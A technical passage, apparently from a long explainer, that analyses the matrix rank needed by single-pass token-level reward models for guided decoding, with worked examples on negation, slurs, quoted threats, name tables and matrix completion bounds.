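| Parity of shared features | $n$ | An artificial matching rule, described below |

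With $K$ topics, the rank stays at $K$ or below even if there are a million contexts. A text that mixes two topics doesn't raise the rank if its rewards are a weighted average of the two topics' lists.

With one permitted token per context, each row has its 1 in a column where all the other rows have 0. No combination of the other rows can produce that 1, so all $n$ rows are independent.

For the parity rule, suppose a token can have any of ten yes-or-no features, and there is one token for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. The context selects some of the features. A token's reward is 1 if it has an even number of the selected features and −1 if it has an odd number. Any two rows of this matrix, which is called a Hadamard matrix, agree in exactly half the columns, so their inner product is zero. Nonzero rows that are mutually perpendicular are independent, so the rank is 1,024, although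 ten bits are enough to describe any context. These ranks are for exact reproduction, and how closely a narrower model could approximate the last two matrices is a separate question.

### Rewards that all flip together

In the sign-flip matrix, rewards depend on the context as much as they can. Every token's reward is 1 in half the contexts and −1 in the other half, so its variance is 1, the maximum for numbers between −1 and 1. Its average is 0, so the token alone gives no information about its reward. Yet a single-pass model of width 1 with trainable embeddings can reproduce the whole matrix by multiplying a hidden state of 1 or −1 by an embedding equal to the token's score.

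If 1,000 contexts each permit a different token, the reward matrix has rank 1,000, which is more than GPT-2 Small's width of 768. Yet each token's reward varies much less than in the sign-flip example. It is 1 in one context and 0 in the other 999, so its variance is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for the sign-flip rewards if they are rescaled to 0 and 1. Context dependence alone therefore doesn't stop a single-pass model from representing the rewards, because a high rank requires many tokens to respond to context in independent ways.

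Yang and colleagues' example of "Korea" after "north" may or may not need a high rank. If moving from domestic history to international politics raises the scores of "Korea" and hundreds of other words by fixed amounts, the move adds one list of scores and so raises the rank by at most 1. It raises the rank by more only if different articles on politics raise the scores of different words.

Two papers suggest that language models' own predictions have much of this simple structure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) study a larger table, with a row for each beginning of a text and columns for the next-token logits after many possible continuations. The output layer limits the rank to $d$ for a single continuation, but would allow a rank of up to $10d$ for ten. Low-rank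 matrices still approximate these tables well, so a model's predictions after one beginning are close to a weighted sum of its predictions after a few others. These results are about logits rather than rewards, and a model's predictions may be simpler than language itself.

### Where real rewards might fall

The rank of a reward matrix can't exceed its number of distinct rows or its number of distinct columns. Contexts with identical rows count as one kind of context, and tokens with identical columns count as one kind of token. So a reward exceeds the rank limit of a model of width 768 only if it distinguishes at least 769 kinds of context and at least 769 kinds of token.

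People have measured how negation changes the sentiment of words. The other placements below are judgements.

**Negation.** If "not" reversed the sentiment of every word, the negated row would be −1 times the original row, and the rank would be 1. Another common theory is that negation moves each score a fixed distance towards the opposite side. The rank is then 2, even if "not", "never" and "cannot" each have their own distance, because every row is a combination of the original scores and their signs. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) reports that negation often makes positive words mildly negative but only makes negative words less negative. If negation multiplies positive scores by one factor and negative scores by another, the rank is again at most 2.

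Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected human judgements of 3,207 words and short phrases and converted them into scores from −1 to 1. Neither reversal nor a fixed shift fitted the scores well. Three words with similar scores came apart after "never":

| | easy | good | better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.598 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
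| After "never" | −0.112 | −0.542 | 0.666 |

("Never better" usually means that things are excellent.) The rows aren't multiples of each other, so this table has rank 2, the most that two rows allow. The phrases use 64 modifiers, including modal verbs such as "might" and adverbs such as "fairly". A complete table would have 65 rows, including one for the unmodified words, so its rank couldn't exceed 65 even if every modifier affected words differently. Real contexts contain much more than one modifier, but a single-pass model seems easily able to handle negation by itself.

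**Slurs.** A slur is hostile in some texts and friendly in others, where members of the targeted group have reclaimed it. Slurs probably don't all switch in the same contexts. If they did, one list of scores would cover them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the targeted communities to judge 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, and tested whether the decision to report a post changed with its author's group membership. When a post discussed the slur itself, the decision was more likely to change for one slur and less likely for another. This evidence is weak because a different group of annotators judged each slur and agreement within the groups was low. But even if every slur followed its own pattern, the rank would stay moderate. With 200 single-token slurs and the same reward for all other tokens, the matrix would have at most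 201 different columns.

Recognising reclaimed use is hard for reasons other than rank. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on the same posts, and none reliably matched the community's judgement. All eight read the whole post before judging it, so the rank limit for next-token rewards can't explain their errors.

**Quoted threats.** If quoting a threat only scales down the penalties on threatening words, the reward is $b(x) + q(x)s(v)$, with $q(x)$ near 1 for an asserted threat and near 0 for a quoted one, and the rank is at most 2. The hard part is computing $q(x)$, especially since informal posts often leave out quotation marks. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied a similar distinction, between people who use hateful language and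 people who repeat it to rebut it. GPT-4 had the lowest average error of the three models they tested on this task, but it still mistook 20% of the rebuttals for hateful use. Newer models may well do better. A wrong $q(x)$ is an error in reading the context, and a larger width at the output layer wouldn't necessarily correct it.

For toxicity in general, the preceding comment in a conversation rarely changes whether a comment is judged toxic. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments from the collection that supplied RAD's toxicity data and had new annotators judge them with the preceding comment in view. The toxic or non-toxic label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments. An exception might be "Keep the hell out" as a reply to someone asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". This result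 doesn't bound the rank, because a thousand rare exceptions can add a thousand to it if each involves a different context and a different token. It also doesn't measure the effect of earlier words in the same comment, because the original and new annotators could both see them. Troshin and colleagues leave open whether some patterns of toxicity need a high rank.

If the reward is 1 for the correct next digit and 0 for every other token, the reward matrix has at most ten nonzero columns, so its rank is at most 10. This limit is the same for simple addition and for the millionth digit of π, because the network does the arithmetic before the output layer. The vocabulary matters more than the difficulty of the arithmetic. Some models have a separate token for every three-digit string, and the rank could be 1,000 for those models.

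A realistic reward can have a very high rank if it permits different names in different documents. For example, 1,000 confidential files might each have their own list of people whom a summary may mention, drawn from 1,000 people whose names begin with different tokens. If the lists are unrelated, the rank will almost certainly be at or near 1,000. The rank would be far lower if permission followed a simple policy. If there were five clearance levels, and all files at a given level had the same list, it would be at most 5. Troshin and colleagues also use names in their example of a high-rank reward, though they leave some of the rewards unknown.

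### Two other meanings of "low-rank"

Troshin and colleagues call RAD-Q a low-rank reward model because its table of contexts by tokens has a limited rank. Two other common techniques have similar names but limit the rank of other matrices.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, described in *LoRA* (2021), fine-tunes a network by freezing a weight matrix $W_0$ and learning an update $BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 768 × 768 matrix with $r = 8$, this reduces the number of trained weights from 589,824 to 12,288. The update has rank at most 8, but $W_0 + BA$ can still have rank 768. The rewards can also change in far more than eight independent ways, because the update passes through the network's later nonlinear layers. A token-input model trained with LoRA therefore doesn't have the kind of rank limit that RAD-Q has, and training all of RAD-Q's weights wouldn't remove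 its limit.

Some reward models have both restrictions. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a GenARM-style reward model to several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It inserts a small $r \times r$ matrix between $B$ and $A$ and adjusts it to the user's priorities. Each weight update still has rank at most $r$, and the output layer separately limits the rank of the token rewards to $d + 1$.

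The other technique factorises a table of users by responses. In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), each row holds one person's rewards for every possible pair of prompt and response. *LoRe* writes each row as a weighted average of a few shared reward functions, so a handful of comparisons is enough to estimate a new user's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar decomposition. A low rank here means that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. With only one user, the table has a single row and a rank of 1, but that row contains the rewards for all texts. The same rewards could have any rank when rearranged as a table of contexts by tokens.

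Sign flips also need only a low rank in these tables, as long as the weights can be negative. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 simulated users who often had opposite tastes. With one shared reward function and non-negative weights, the model predicted 51% of held-out preferences, about as good as guessing. Accuracy rose to 89% when the weights could be negative, and also when they stayed non-negative but the model had a second reward function, which could act as the opposite of the first. These figures measure only how often the model predicted which response a user prefers, so they don't show that the underlying rewards have rank 1.

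## When most rewards are never observed

The ranks in the last section assume that every entry of the reward matrix is known, but a training set contains only a small fraction of the entries. A labelled comment of ten tokens supplies ten entries, one in each of ten rows. The first is the reward of its first token after the empty context, the second is the reward of its second token after the first, and so on. For GPT-2, each row has 50,257 columns, so the other 50,256 entries in each of those rows stay unobserved unless another comment begins with the same words.

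Troshin and colleagues therefore treat reward training as matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from some of its entries. Recommender systems solve the same problem when they predict how a user would rate films the user hasn't seen. Apart from the error due to conflicting labels, RAD's loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over only the observed entries, $\Omega$. So a single-pass model of width 768 may be able to fit its training data exactly even if the true reward matrix has a rank of 50,000, because it only needs a matrix of rank 768 or less that agrees with the true one on $\Omega$.

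### Minimal rank

The lowest rank that any filled-in version of a partial table can have is its minimal rank, a definition that Grossmann and Woerdeman (2017), in *Fractional Minimal Rank*, also use:

$$\operatorname{minrank}_\Omega(R) = \min\{\operatorname{rank}(M) : M[x,v] = R[x,v] \text{ for all } (x,v)\in\Omega\}.$$

Suppose the training set has three reviews: "The film was great" with label 1, "The film was dull" with label 0, and "The film was never dull" with label 1. Two of the rows are then

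| Context | great | dull | never |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The film was never | ? | 1 | ? |

The minimal rank of these two rows is 2. The "great" and "dull" columns form a 2 × 2 table with determinant $1 \times 1 - 0 \times\, ? = 1$, so its rows are independent whatever number replaces the question mark.

A partial table of 0 and 1 labels, with at least one 1, has a minimal rank of 1 exactly when no observed 0 has a 1 both in its row and in its column. This follows from a criterion for general tables that *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion* (Kubjas and Metsälampi, 2026) restates from older work. The 0 for "dull" after "The film was" rules out rank 1, because "great" has a 1 in the same row and "never dull" puts a 1 in the same column. Real training sets must contain many such cases, so their minimal rank is certainly above 1.

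Beyond rank 1, finding the minimal rank of a partial table is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Gillis and Glineur prove in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) that even finding the best rank-1 approximation is NP-hard when entries are missing. In practice, one looks for a low-rank completion, and the rank of any completion found is an upper bound on the minimal rank.

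### Rows with few observations

If every row has only one observed entry, the minimal rank is 1 (or 0, if they are all zero). Troshin and colleagues show this by copying each row's known value across the row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&?&?\\?&4&?\\?&?&3\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\4&4&4\\3&3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

RAD-Q can fit the training data perfectly with its baseline alone, without steering the text at all. Strong steering in any direction can fit the data equally well. Each context $x$ has one observed token $v_x$, with label $y_x$. For any nonzero token scores $s(v)$, let $g(x) = y_x/s(v_x)$. The table with entries $g(x)s(v)$ then has rank 1 and matches every label.

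Most rows in a real training set probably look like this, because a comment of any length soon departs from all the others. Troshin and colleagues prove that such rows add at most 1 to the minimal rank in total, however many there are. Put all the single-entry rows in one block and the remaining rows in another. The first block has a completion of rank 1, and stacking two blocks gives a table whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. With $\Omega_2$ for the observed entries that share a row with at least one other,

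$$\operatorname{minrank}_{\Omega}(R) \le 1 + \operatorname{minrank}_{\Omega_2}(R).$$

Rows with a single known reward often don't increase the rank. If that reward is for token $v$, the row can be completed as a multiple of any other row that has a nonzero reward for $v$. Kubjas and Metsälampi use this step in their proofs. The extra 1 is needed only when the rest of the completed table has only zeros in the column for $v$.

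A similar argument covers rows with more entries. Suppose that no row has more than $k$ observed entries. Then the minimal rank is at most $k$, which one can show by building a completion:

1. Give each token $v$ a different number $t_v$ and the vector $(1, t_v, t_v^2, \dots, t_v^{k-1})$. Any $k$ of these vectors are linearly independent (they form a Vandermonde matrix, whose determinant is nonzero when the $t_v$ all differ).
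2. For each context, look for $k$ weights whose inner product with each observed token's vector equals that token's reward. This is a system of at most $k$ equations in $k$ unknowns, and it has a solution because the vectors are independent.
3. Use the same weights to fill in the rest of the row. Every row is now a weighted sum of the same $k$ rows, so the rank is at most $k$.

A few very common contexts don't spoil the bound. If $q_k$ rows have more than $k$ observed entries, complete the other rows at rank $k$ and let each of the $q_k$ rows add 1:

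$$\operatorname{minrank}_\Omega(R) \le k + q_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

In the film example, one row has more than one observed entry, so $k = 1$ gives $1 + 1 = 2$, the correct value.

To exceed a width of 768, a training set must have a minimal rank of at least 769, which requires $q_k \ge 769 - k$ for every $k$. Taking $k = 384$, at least 385 contexts must each occur with at least 385 different next tokens. Openings such as "I" or "You are" could well provide that many in two million comments, so this count doesn't settle whether RAD's training data fit within the limit. (Troshin and colleagues' numerical factorisations come very close to fitting them at rank 768.) Adding up the conditions for $k = 0$ to 768 gives a minimum of

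$$769 + 768 + \dots + 1 = 296{,}065$$

observed entries, arranged in the right way. The general minimum for forcing rank $r$ is $r(r+1)/2$. It also follows from a broader theorem in de Seguins Pazzis (2011), *Large affine spaces of matrices with rank bounded below*, which Meshulam first proved for real matrices.

Frozen embeddings are also less limiting when data are sparse. RAD-Q can't represent an arbitrary list of scores for all 50,257 tokens. But if a context has $j$ observed next tokens whose embeddings are linearly independent, some hidden state gives each one exactly the right score, even with $w = 0$ and $W$ equal to the identity matrix. With 768-dimensional embeddings, $j$ can be as large as 768. The hidden state may need a very large norm if some of the embeddings are nearly linearly dependent.

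### One missing entry in a full table

At the other extreme is a square table with a single blank. Troshin and colleagues prove that in a random $k \times k$ table, one missing entry almost always allows a completion of rank $k-1$ or less. Call the missing value $z$ and reorder the rows and columns so that it stands in the top left corner. The determinant is then

$$\det(M) = z D + C,$$

where $D$ is the determinant of the table without its first row and column, and $C$ doesn't depend on $z$. If $D$ is not zero, setting $z = -C/D$ makes the determinant zero, so the rank falls below $k$. For example, with $z$ and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, the determinant is $4z - 6$. Setting $z = 1.5$ makes the second row twice the first.

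When the entries come from a continuous distribution, $D$ is nonzero with probability one, but labels of exactly 0 and 1 don't come from such a distribution. In the film example, the missing reward for "great" is multiplied by the 0 under "dull", so no value for it lowers the table's rank. If the three known entries of a 2 × 2 table are independent fair-coin labels, this happens one time in eight.

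With more blanks, one can compare the number of observed entries with the number of values that a low-rank matrix leaves free to choose. An $n_1 \times n_2$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(n_1 + n_2 - r)$ degrees of freedom, so it can't usually match more observations than that. Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2018), in *Matrix completion with deterministic pattern*, make this precise. For any pattern of $m$ observed entries, and for almost all values of those entries, every completion has rank at least

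$$\frac{n_1+n_2}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{(n_1+n_2)^2}{4} - m}.$$

For a $k \times k$ table with one blank, this equals $k - 1$, so the single blank lowers the rank by exactly 1. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table with 20,000 observed entries, it equals 10.05, so the minimal rank is at least 11. Even if the true matrix has rank 5, arbitrarily small errors in the observed values can raise the minimal rank to 11 or more.

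The two bounds are equal when many contexts each have few observed rewards. If each of $N$ contexts has two observed rewards, the minimal rank is at most 2. A rank-1 matrix has only $N + 50{,}256$ degrees of freedom, which is fewer than the $2N$ observations when $N$ exceeds 50,256. For almost all values of the observed rewards, the minimal rank is then exactly 2, even with millions of contexts.

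### The name table

Some partial tables keep their full rank with almost half their entries missing. In Troshin and colleagues' example, the contexts are $n$ first names and the tokens are $n$ last names. The reward is 1 for the last name that belongs to the first name, and these ones lie on the diagonal. The data also contain a reward of 0 for every pair below the diagonal, while the pairs above it never occur. With four names, the table is

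$$\begin{pmatrix}1&?&?&?\\0&1&?&?\\0&0&1&?\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All entries below the diagonal are zero, so the table is triangular whatever values replace the question marks. Its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which is 1, so its rank is $n$. With 1,024 names, 523,776 of the 1,048,576 entries (49.95%) are missing, and the minimal rank is 1,024. A single-pass model of width 768 therefore can't fit the observed entries exactly.

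The $n(n+1)/2$ observed entries are the fewest that can force rank $n$. For example, if the reward for first name 3 with last name 2 were also unknown, we could set it and the reward for first name 2 with last name 3 to 1, and every other blank to 0. Rows 2 and 3 would then be identical, so the rank would be $n-1$.

A general rule applies to tables with ones on the diagonal and zeros in every other known entry. An arrow goes from name $i$ to name $j$ whenever the reward for first name $i$ with last name $j$ is unknown. The minimal rank is $n$ exactly when no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Dau, Skachek and Chee (2012), in *Optimal Index Codes with Near-Extreme Rates*, give this rule for a broadcasting problem, where the minimal rank is the length of the shortest linear code that serves receivers who already know some of the messages. In ordinary text, both "Ada Turing" and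 "Alan Lovelace" would probably be missing, and these two gaps alone would make a loop, so the minimal rank would be less than $n$.

The name table also depends on many wrong answers. If the texts contained only correct names, each row would have a single observed 1, and the minimal rank would be 1. Each of the later rows needs hundreds of last names labelled as wrong. A training set might contain these if someone deliberately wrote contrasting examples, but comments and reviews collected from the web seem unlikely to contain them.

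Finally, the zeros have to be exact. Grossmann and Woerdeman quote a formula for the minimal rank of tables whose known entries form a triangle. Let $P_i$ be the rank of the block formed by rows $i$ to $n$ and columns 1 to $i$, and let $Q_i$ be the rank of the same block without row $i$. Then

$$\operatorname{minrank} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} Q_i .$$

In the name table, each $P_i$ is 1 and each $Q_i$ is 0, so the formula gives $n$ again. Suppose every observed zero is replaced by a random number between 0 and 0.000001. The blocks then almost surely have the highest rank that their shapes allow, and for even $n$ the formula gives $n/2$. For $n = 1{,}024$, a change too small to matter for steering therefore lowers the minimal rank from 1,024 to 512, which is within a width of 768.

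### Fitting the name table almost exactly

If the fit need only be approximate, a rank of 1 is enough for the name table. Take a number $c$ greater than 1 and give first name $i$ and last name $j$ the reward

$$M_{ij} = c^{\,j-i} = c^{-i}\, c^{\,j}.$$

This is a factor for the row times a factor for the column, so $M$ has rank 1. With four names and $c = 100$,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&100&10^4&10^6\\0.01&1&100&10^4\\10^{-4}&0.01&1&100\\10^{-6}&10^{-4}&0.01&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

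The diagonal entries are exactly right. Below the diagonal, where the rewards should be 0, the largest entry is $1/c$, so increasing $c$ makes the error arbitrarily small. With 1,024 names and $c = 100$, the largest entry there is 0.01 and the mean squared error over the observed entries is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. This is far below the $10^{-4}$ or more that remained when Troshin and colleagues trained RAD-Q on a table of this kind. A narrow single-pass model therefore cannot fit the name table exactly, but a rank-1 matrix can fit the observed entries to within any positive error.

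Gillis and Glineur give the two-name case as an example of a problem with no best solution, where the error can approach zero but never reach it. This can't happen when the whole table is known, because the limit of a sequence of low-rank matrices also has low rank. When entries are missing, the sequence may have no limit, since the values in the unseen positions can grow without bound.

The rank-1 fit can predict very large rewards for combinations that are never observed. In the four-name example, it predicts a reward of 1 for the first person's correct last name and a million for the fourth person's last name. If both were candidates, the model would choose the wrong one at any practical $\beta$. With 1,024 names, the largest prediction would be $100^{1023}$, or $10^{2046}$, which is far above the maximum of about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks often use.

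Every other rank-1 fit for two names has the same problem. If the two correct pairs score within $\varepsilon$ of 1 and the wrong pair scores within $\varepsilon$ of 0, the missing entry must have an absolute value of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon$, which is about 98 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

A higher rank allows much smaller predictions. Group the names in twos, and for each group use the block

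$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ 1/c & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

with zeros everywhere outside the blocks. The first row of a block is $c$ times the second, so each block has rank 1 and the whole table has rank $n/2$. The observed entries are still right to within $1/c$, and no prediction is larger than $c$. For 1,024 names this takes rank 512. A model of width 768 could leave 512 names ungrouped and form 256 groups from the rest, since $512 + 256 = 768$. With $c = 100$, it would then fit all the observed rewards to within 0.01, and only 256 of the half million unseen pairs would get a reward of 100. The others would get 0.

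Predicting a reward of 100 for a wrong name is still a serious error, but the squared loss on the observed entries doesn't penalise it. RAD-Q's extra penalty on the token terms of random tokens also covers unseen pairs, so it pushes training away from fits that depend on a few enormous predictions.

### Inferring the true rank from partial data

The true reward matrix is one of the completions, so its rank is at least the minimal rank. If the minimal rank were 1,024, no single-pass model of width 768 could represent the true reward exactly. A low minimal rank doesn't imply that such a model can represent it, because the true reward might have a high rank even if a low-rank matrix agrees with everything observed, as Troshin and colleagues acknowledge in the second version of their paper.

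The full reward table can have the highest possible rank even when a table of rank 1 fits every observed reward. With 1,000 countries, a reward of 1 for the right capital and 0 for every other token has rank 1,000. If the training texts name only correct capitals, every observed reward is 1, so a table filled with ones, which has rank 1, fits them all. If the training data also includes one wrong answer per country, labelled 0, a table of rank at most 2 still fits, because no row has more than two observed entries.

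Nor does a low-rank fit usually determine the missing rewards. In the case of more than 50,256 contexts with two observed rewards each, the rank-2 completions typically form a family with

$$2(N + 50{,}257 - 2) - 2N = 100{,}510$$

degrees of freedom. All of them fit the data equally well and many would steer generation differently. For most values of the observed entries, Shapiro and colleagues show, the lowest-rank completion can be unique only if the number of observations exactly equals the degrees of freedom of a matrix of that rank.

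A few entries can sometimes suffice to recover a whole matrix. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, prove that one can recover most $n \times n$ matrices of rank $r$, with very high probability, from on the order of $n^{1.2} r \log n$ entries if the rank isn't too large. But they assume that the observed entries are a uniformly random sample. In reward training, the observed entries are the words that people chose to write, so common tokens after common openings appear repeatedly and most other combinations never do. *A deterministic theory of low rank matrix completion* (2019) gives a pattern of known entries that covers a substantial fraction of the matrix but makes even approximate recovery impossible at a rank of only three. The paper argues that recovery requires the known entries to remain dense however one reorders the rows and columns. A reward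 matrix is far from meeting this condition, since grouping the rare contexts together and the rare tokens together produces a huge block with almost no observed entries.

Even if we knew the 768 rows of $A$ exactly and the true reward matrix were a product $HA$, each context would still have 768 unknown weights, and a context with one observed reward supplies only one equation for finding them. A trained network computes the weights from the words of the context, so similar contexts can share information, but we can't tell from the minimal rank whether the resulting rewards are right. Guided decoding depends on these rewards, because when it chooses among 20 candidate tokens in a context with one observed continuation, the training data contain no reward for at least 19 of them.

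## How closely the rewards must be matched

A reward model doesn't need perfect scores to choose good tokens, so the rank needed for an exact match may overstate the rank needed for steering. The sixth step of the argument against single-pass models assumes instead that any wrong reward makes the steering worse. Whether that holds depends on the standard the scores have to meet. The standard could be exact rewards, a small mean squared error over the whole table, a small maximum error for any single entry, or only the right order of tokens in each context.

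The approximate rank of a matrix is the lowest rank of any matrix within a given error of it. This rank depends heavily on how one measures the error.

### One permitted token per context

With $n = 1{,}024$ contexts and tokens, the rule that permits a different token in each context has rank 1,024. A single-pass model of width 768 cannot reach that rank.

The best approximation by squared error comes from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, the best fit of rank $d$ keeps the $d$ largest singular values, and its total squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. This matrix has 1,024 singular values, all equal to 1, so the best fit of rank 768 leaves a total squared error of 256. Spread over the table, the mean squared error is

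$$\frac{256}{1{,}024^2} \approx 0.00024 .$$

One fit that attains this minimum puts the tokens into groups of four. In each context, it gives the permitted token 0.75, the other three tokens in its group −0.25, and all other tokens 0. The rows of each 4 × 4 block add up to zero, so each block has rank 3, and the 256 blocks together have rank 768. Other fits also give the permitted token 0.75 but spread the error more evenly, with the scores of the other tokens typically about 0.014 in size.

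Both kinds of fit get the largest entry in every row wrong by a quarter but can still rank the permitted token first in every context. Raising $\beta$ by a third makes up for most of the lost reward gap.

At the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, mean squared error becomes a poor guide to steering. With 50,257 contexts and as many tokens, a best fit of rank 768 gives the permitted token an average score of 768/50,257, or 0.015. Its mean squared error is 0.0000196, compared with 0.0000199 for a table of zeros, which doesn't steer at all.

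Another table of rank 768 steers much better and has a far larger mean squared error:

1. Give each token a random vector of 768 entries, each equal to $1/\sqrt{768}$ or $-1/\sqrt{768}$.
2. In each context, use the permitted token's vector as the hidden state.
3. The permitted token then scores exactly 1. Every other token's score is an average of 768 random signs, typically about 0.036 in size.

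By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given wrong token's score exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-768\varepsilon^2/2}$. Summing this bound over all pairs of tokens shows that some choice of vectors keeps every wrong score within 0.24 of zero. The permitted token therefore leads by at least 0.76 in all 50,257 contexts, although the mean squared error is 0.0013, about 65 times that of the table of zeros. For a fixed largest error $\varepsilon$, a rank of about $4\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, which grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size $n$.

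(RAD's training loss doesn't average over the whole table, so training wouldn't necessarily favour the useless fit.)

### How large an error is harmless

If no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the difference between two scores is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the odds between the two tokens are wrong by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is 1.22 at $\beta = 10$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 100$. So the tolerable error depends on the intended steering strength $\beta$.

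If every reward is matched to within $\varepsilon$, two tokens keep their order when their true rewards differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the match can be meaningless. For example, a table filled with 0.5 has rank 1 and is within 0.5 of any table of zeros and ones.

A small mean error can also hide a large error exactly where the reward matters. Suppose that each context states a budget, the next token is one of 1,024 prices, and the reward is 1 for a price within the budget and 0 for a price above it. With budgets and prices in increasing order, the reward matrix has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. With four prices it is

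$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is $n$, but most of its singular values are small. The $k$th largest is

$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{2\sin\left(\frac{(2k-1)\pi}{2(2n+1)}\right)} .$$

For $n = 1{,}024$, the best fit of rank 32 has a mean squared error of 0.0032, so a typical error is about 0.06. The errors are concentrated near the diagonal, because a few smooth waves can't reproduce a sudden step. For a budget in the middle of the range, the highest affordable price should score 1 more than the next price up. In the rank-32 fit the gap is about

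$$\frac{2d}{2n+1} = \frac{64}{2{,}049} \approx 0.031 .$$

At $\beta = 10$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, but a gap of 0.031 multiplies them by only 1.4. The model would make prices far over the budget much less likely but have little effect on one just above it. GPT-2 Small's width of 768 would be ample here, since it raises the gap to about 0.75.

If only the order matters, a rank of 1 is enough for this reward. A fixed list of scores that falls steadily as the price rises never puts an unaffordable price above an affordable one, whatever the budget. But it also favours lower prices over higher ones that are equally affordable. If neighbouring prices differ by 1 point, the lowest price scores 511 points more than the 512th, even when the budget covers both. Ranking every affordable price above every unaffordable one therefore doesn't guarantee reasonable steering.

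### Putting one token first

Ranking the right token first needs very little rank. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary and any number of contexts. Their construction places the token embeddings at different points on a circle of radius 1. To put token $v$ first, the network outputs a hidden state that points towards it,

$$h(x) = \alpha\, e(v), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

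The inner product of $h(x)$ with $e(v)$ is $\alpha$. With any other point on the circle, it is $\alpha$ times the cosine of the angle between that point and $e(v)$, which is smaller. As $\alpha$ increases from zero, the token's softmax probability rises continuously from $1/|V|$ towards 1, so the model can also match the top token's probability as closely as one likes.

The proof allows numbers of any size and precision. If 50,257 tokens are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 0.000125 radians apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.000000008 below 1. A reward gap of 1 between neighbours then requires a hidden state of length 128 million. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round the cosine to 1 and lose the difference. The random vectors above need 768 dimensions but not this precision. Whether training finds either arrangement is a separate question, which Godey and Artzi study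 through the gradients that reach the hidden state.

Even with unlimited precision, a token can never score higher than every other token if its embedding lies strictly inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them). Its embedding is a weighted average of other embeddings, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and at least one of them scores as high or higher.

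Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for tokens that can never come first in 7 language models and 143 translation models. For each token, they started with a quick search for a hidden state that ranks it first. When the search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds such a hidden state or proves that none exists. Only 13 models, all of them for translation, had such tokens, and nearly all of the tokens were rare or noisy. The models were up to 1,024 dimensions wide. Earlier work had found the problem in small language models, but the effect faded at around 200 dimensions.

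The same test applies to RAD-Q with frozen embeddings, because an invertible matrix $W$ moves all the embeddings together and so doesn't change which ones lie inside the hull. Grivas and colleagues also cite a speech recogniser whose builders replaced the output layer with a low-rank one. This cut the system's parameters by 30–50% without increasing its word error rate.

### Putting several tokens ahead of the rest

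A narrow model may be able to rank any token first and still be unable to produce most orderings. In two dimensions, the scores of any two tokens are equal along a line through the origin. The lines for $k$ tokens divide the plane into at most $k(k-1)$ sectors, each with its own ordering. Four tokens therefore have at most 12 of their 24 possible orderings, as Grivas and colleagues also show, and 20 tokens have at most 380 of more than $2 \times 10^{18}$.

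The film words do slightly worse, with only 8 possible orderings, because their embeddings form a square and some of the lines coincide. Any of the four words can come first, but "great" and "awful" can't both score above "fine" and "dull", because the two pairs always have the same total score. A model of this width therefore can't represent a reward that favours strong words of either kind, even if only the order has to be correct.

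*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives a more familiar example, in which the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" roughly form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, no hidden state could score both "king" and "woman" above both "queen" and "man". The paper attributes the difficulty to output embeddings that are the same in all contexts and similar for similar words.

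With trainable embeddings, $2m + 1$ dimensions are enough to separate any $m$ tokens from the rest. Give each token a different number $t_v$ and the embedding

$$e(v) = (1, t_v, t_v^2, \dots, t_v^{2m}) .$$

These points lie on what mathematicians call the moment curve. An inner product with such an embedding is a polynomial in $t_v$ of degree up to $2m$, and the entries of the hidden state are its coefficients. To select the tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$, let the hidden state hold the coefficients of

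$$p(t) = \delta - (t - t_{v_1})^2 (t - t_{v_2})^2 \cdots (t - t_{v_m})^2 ,$$

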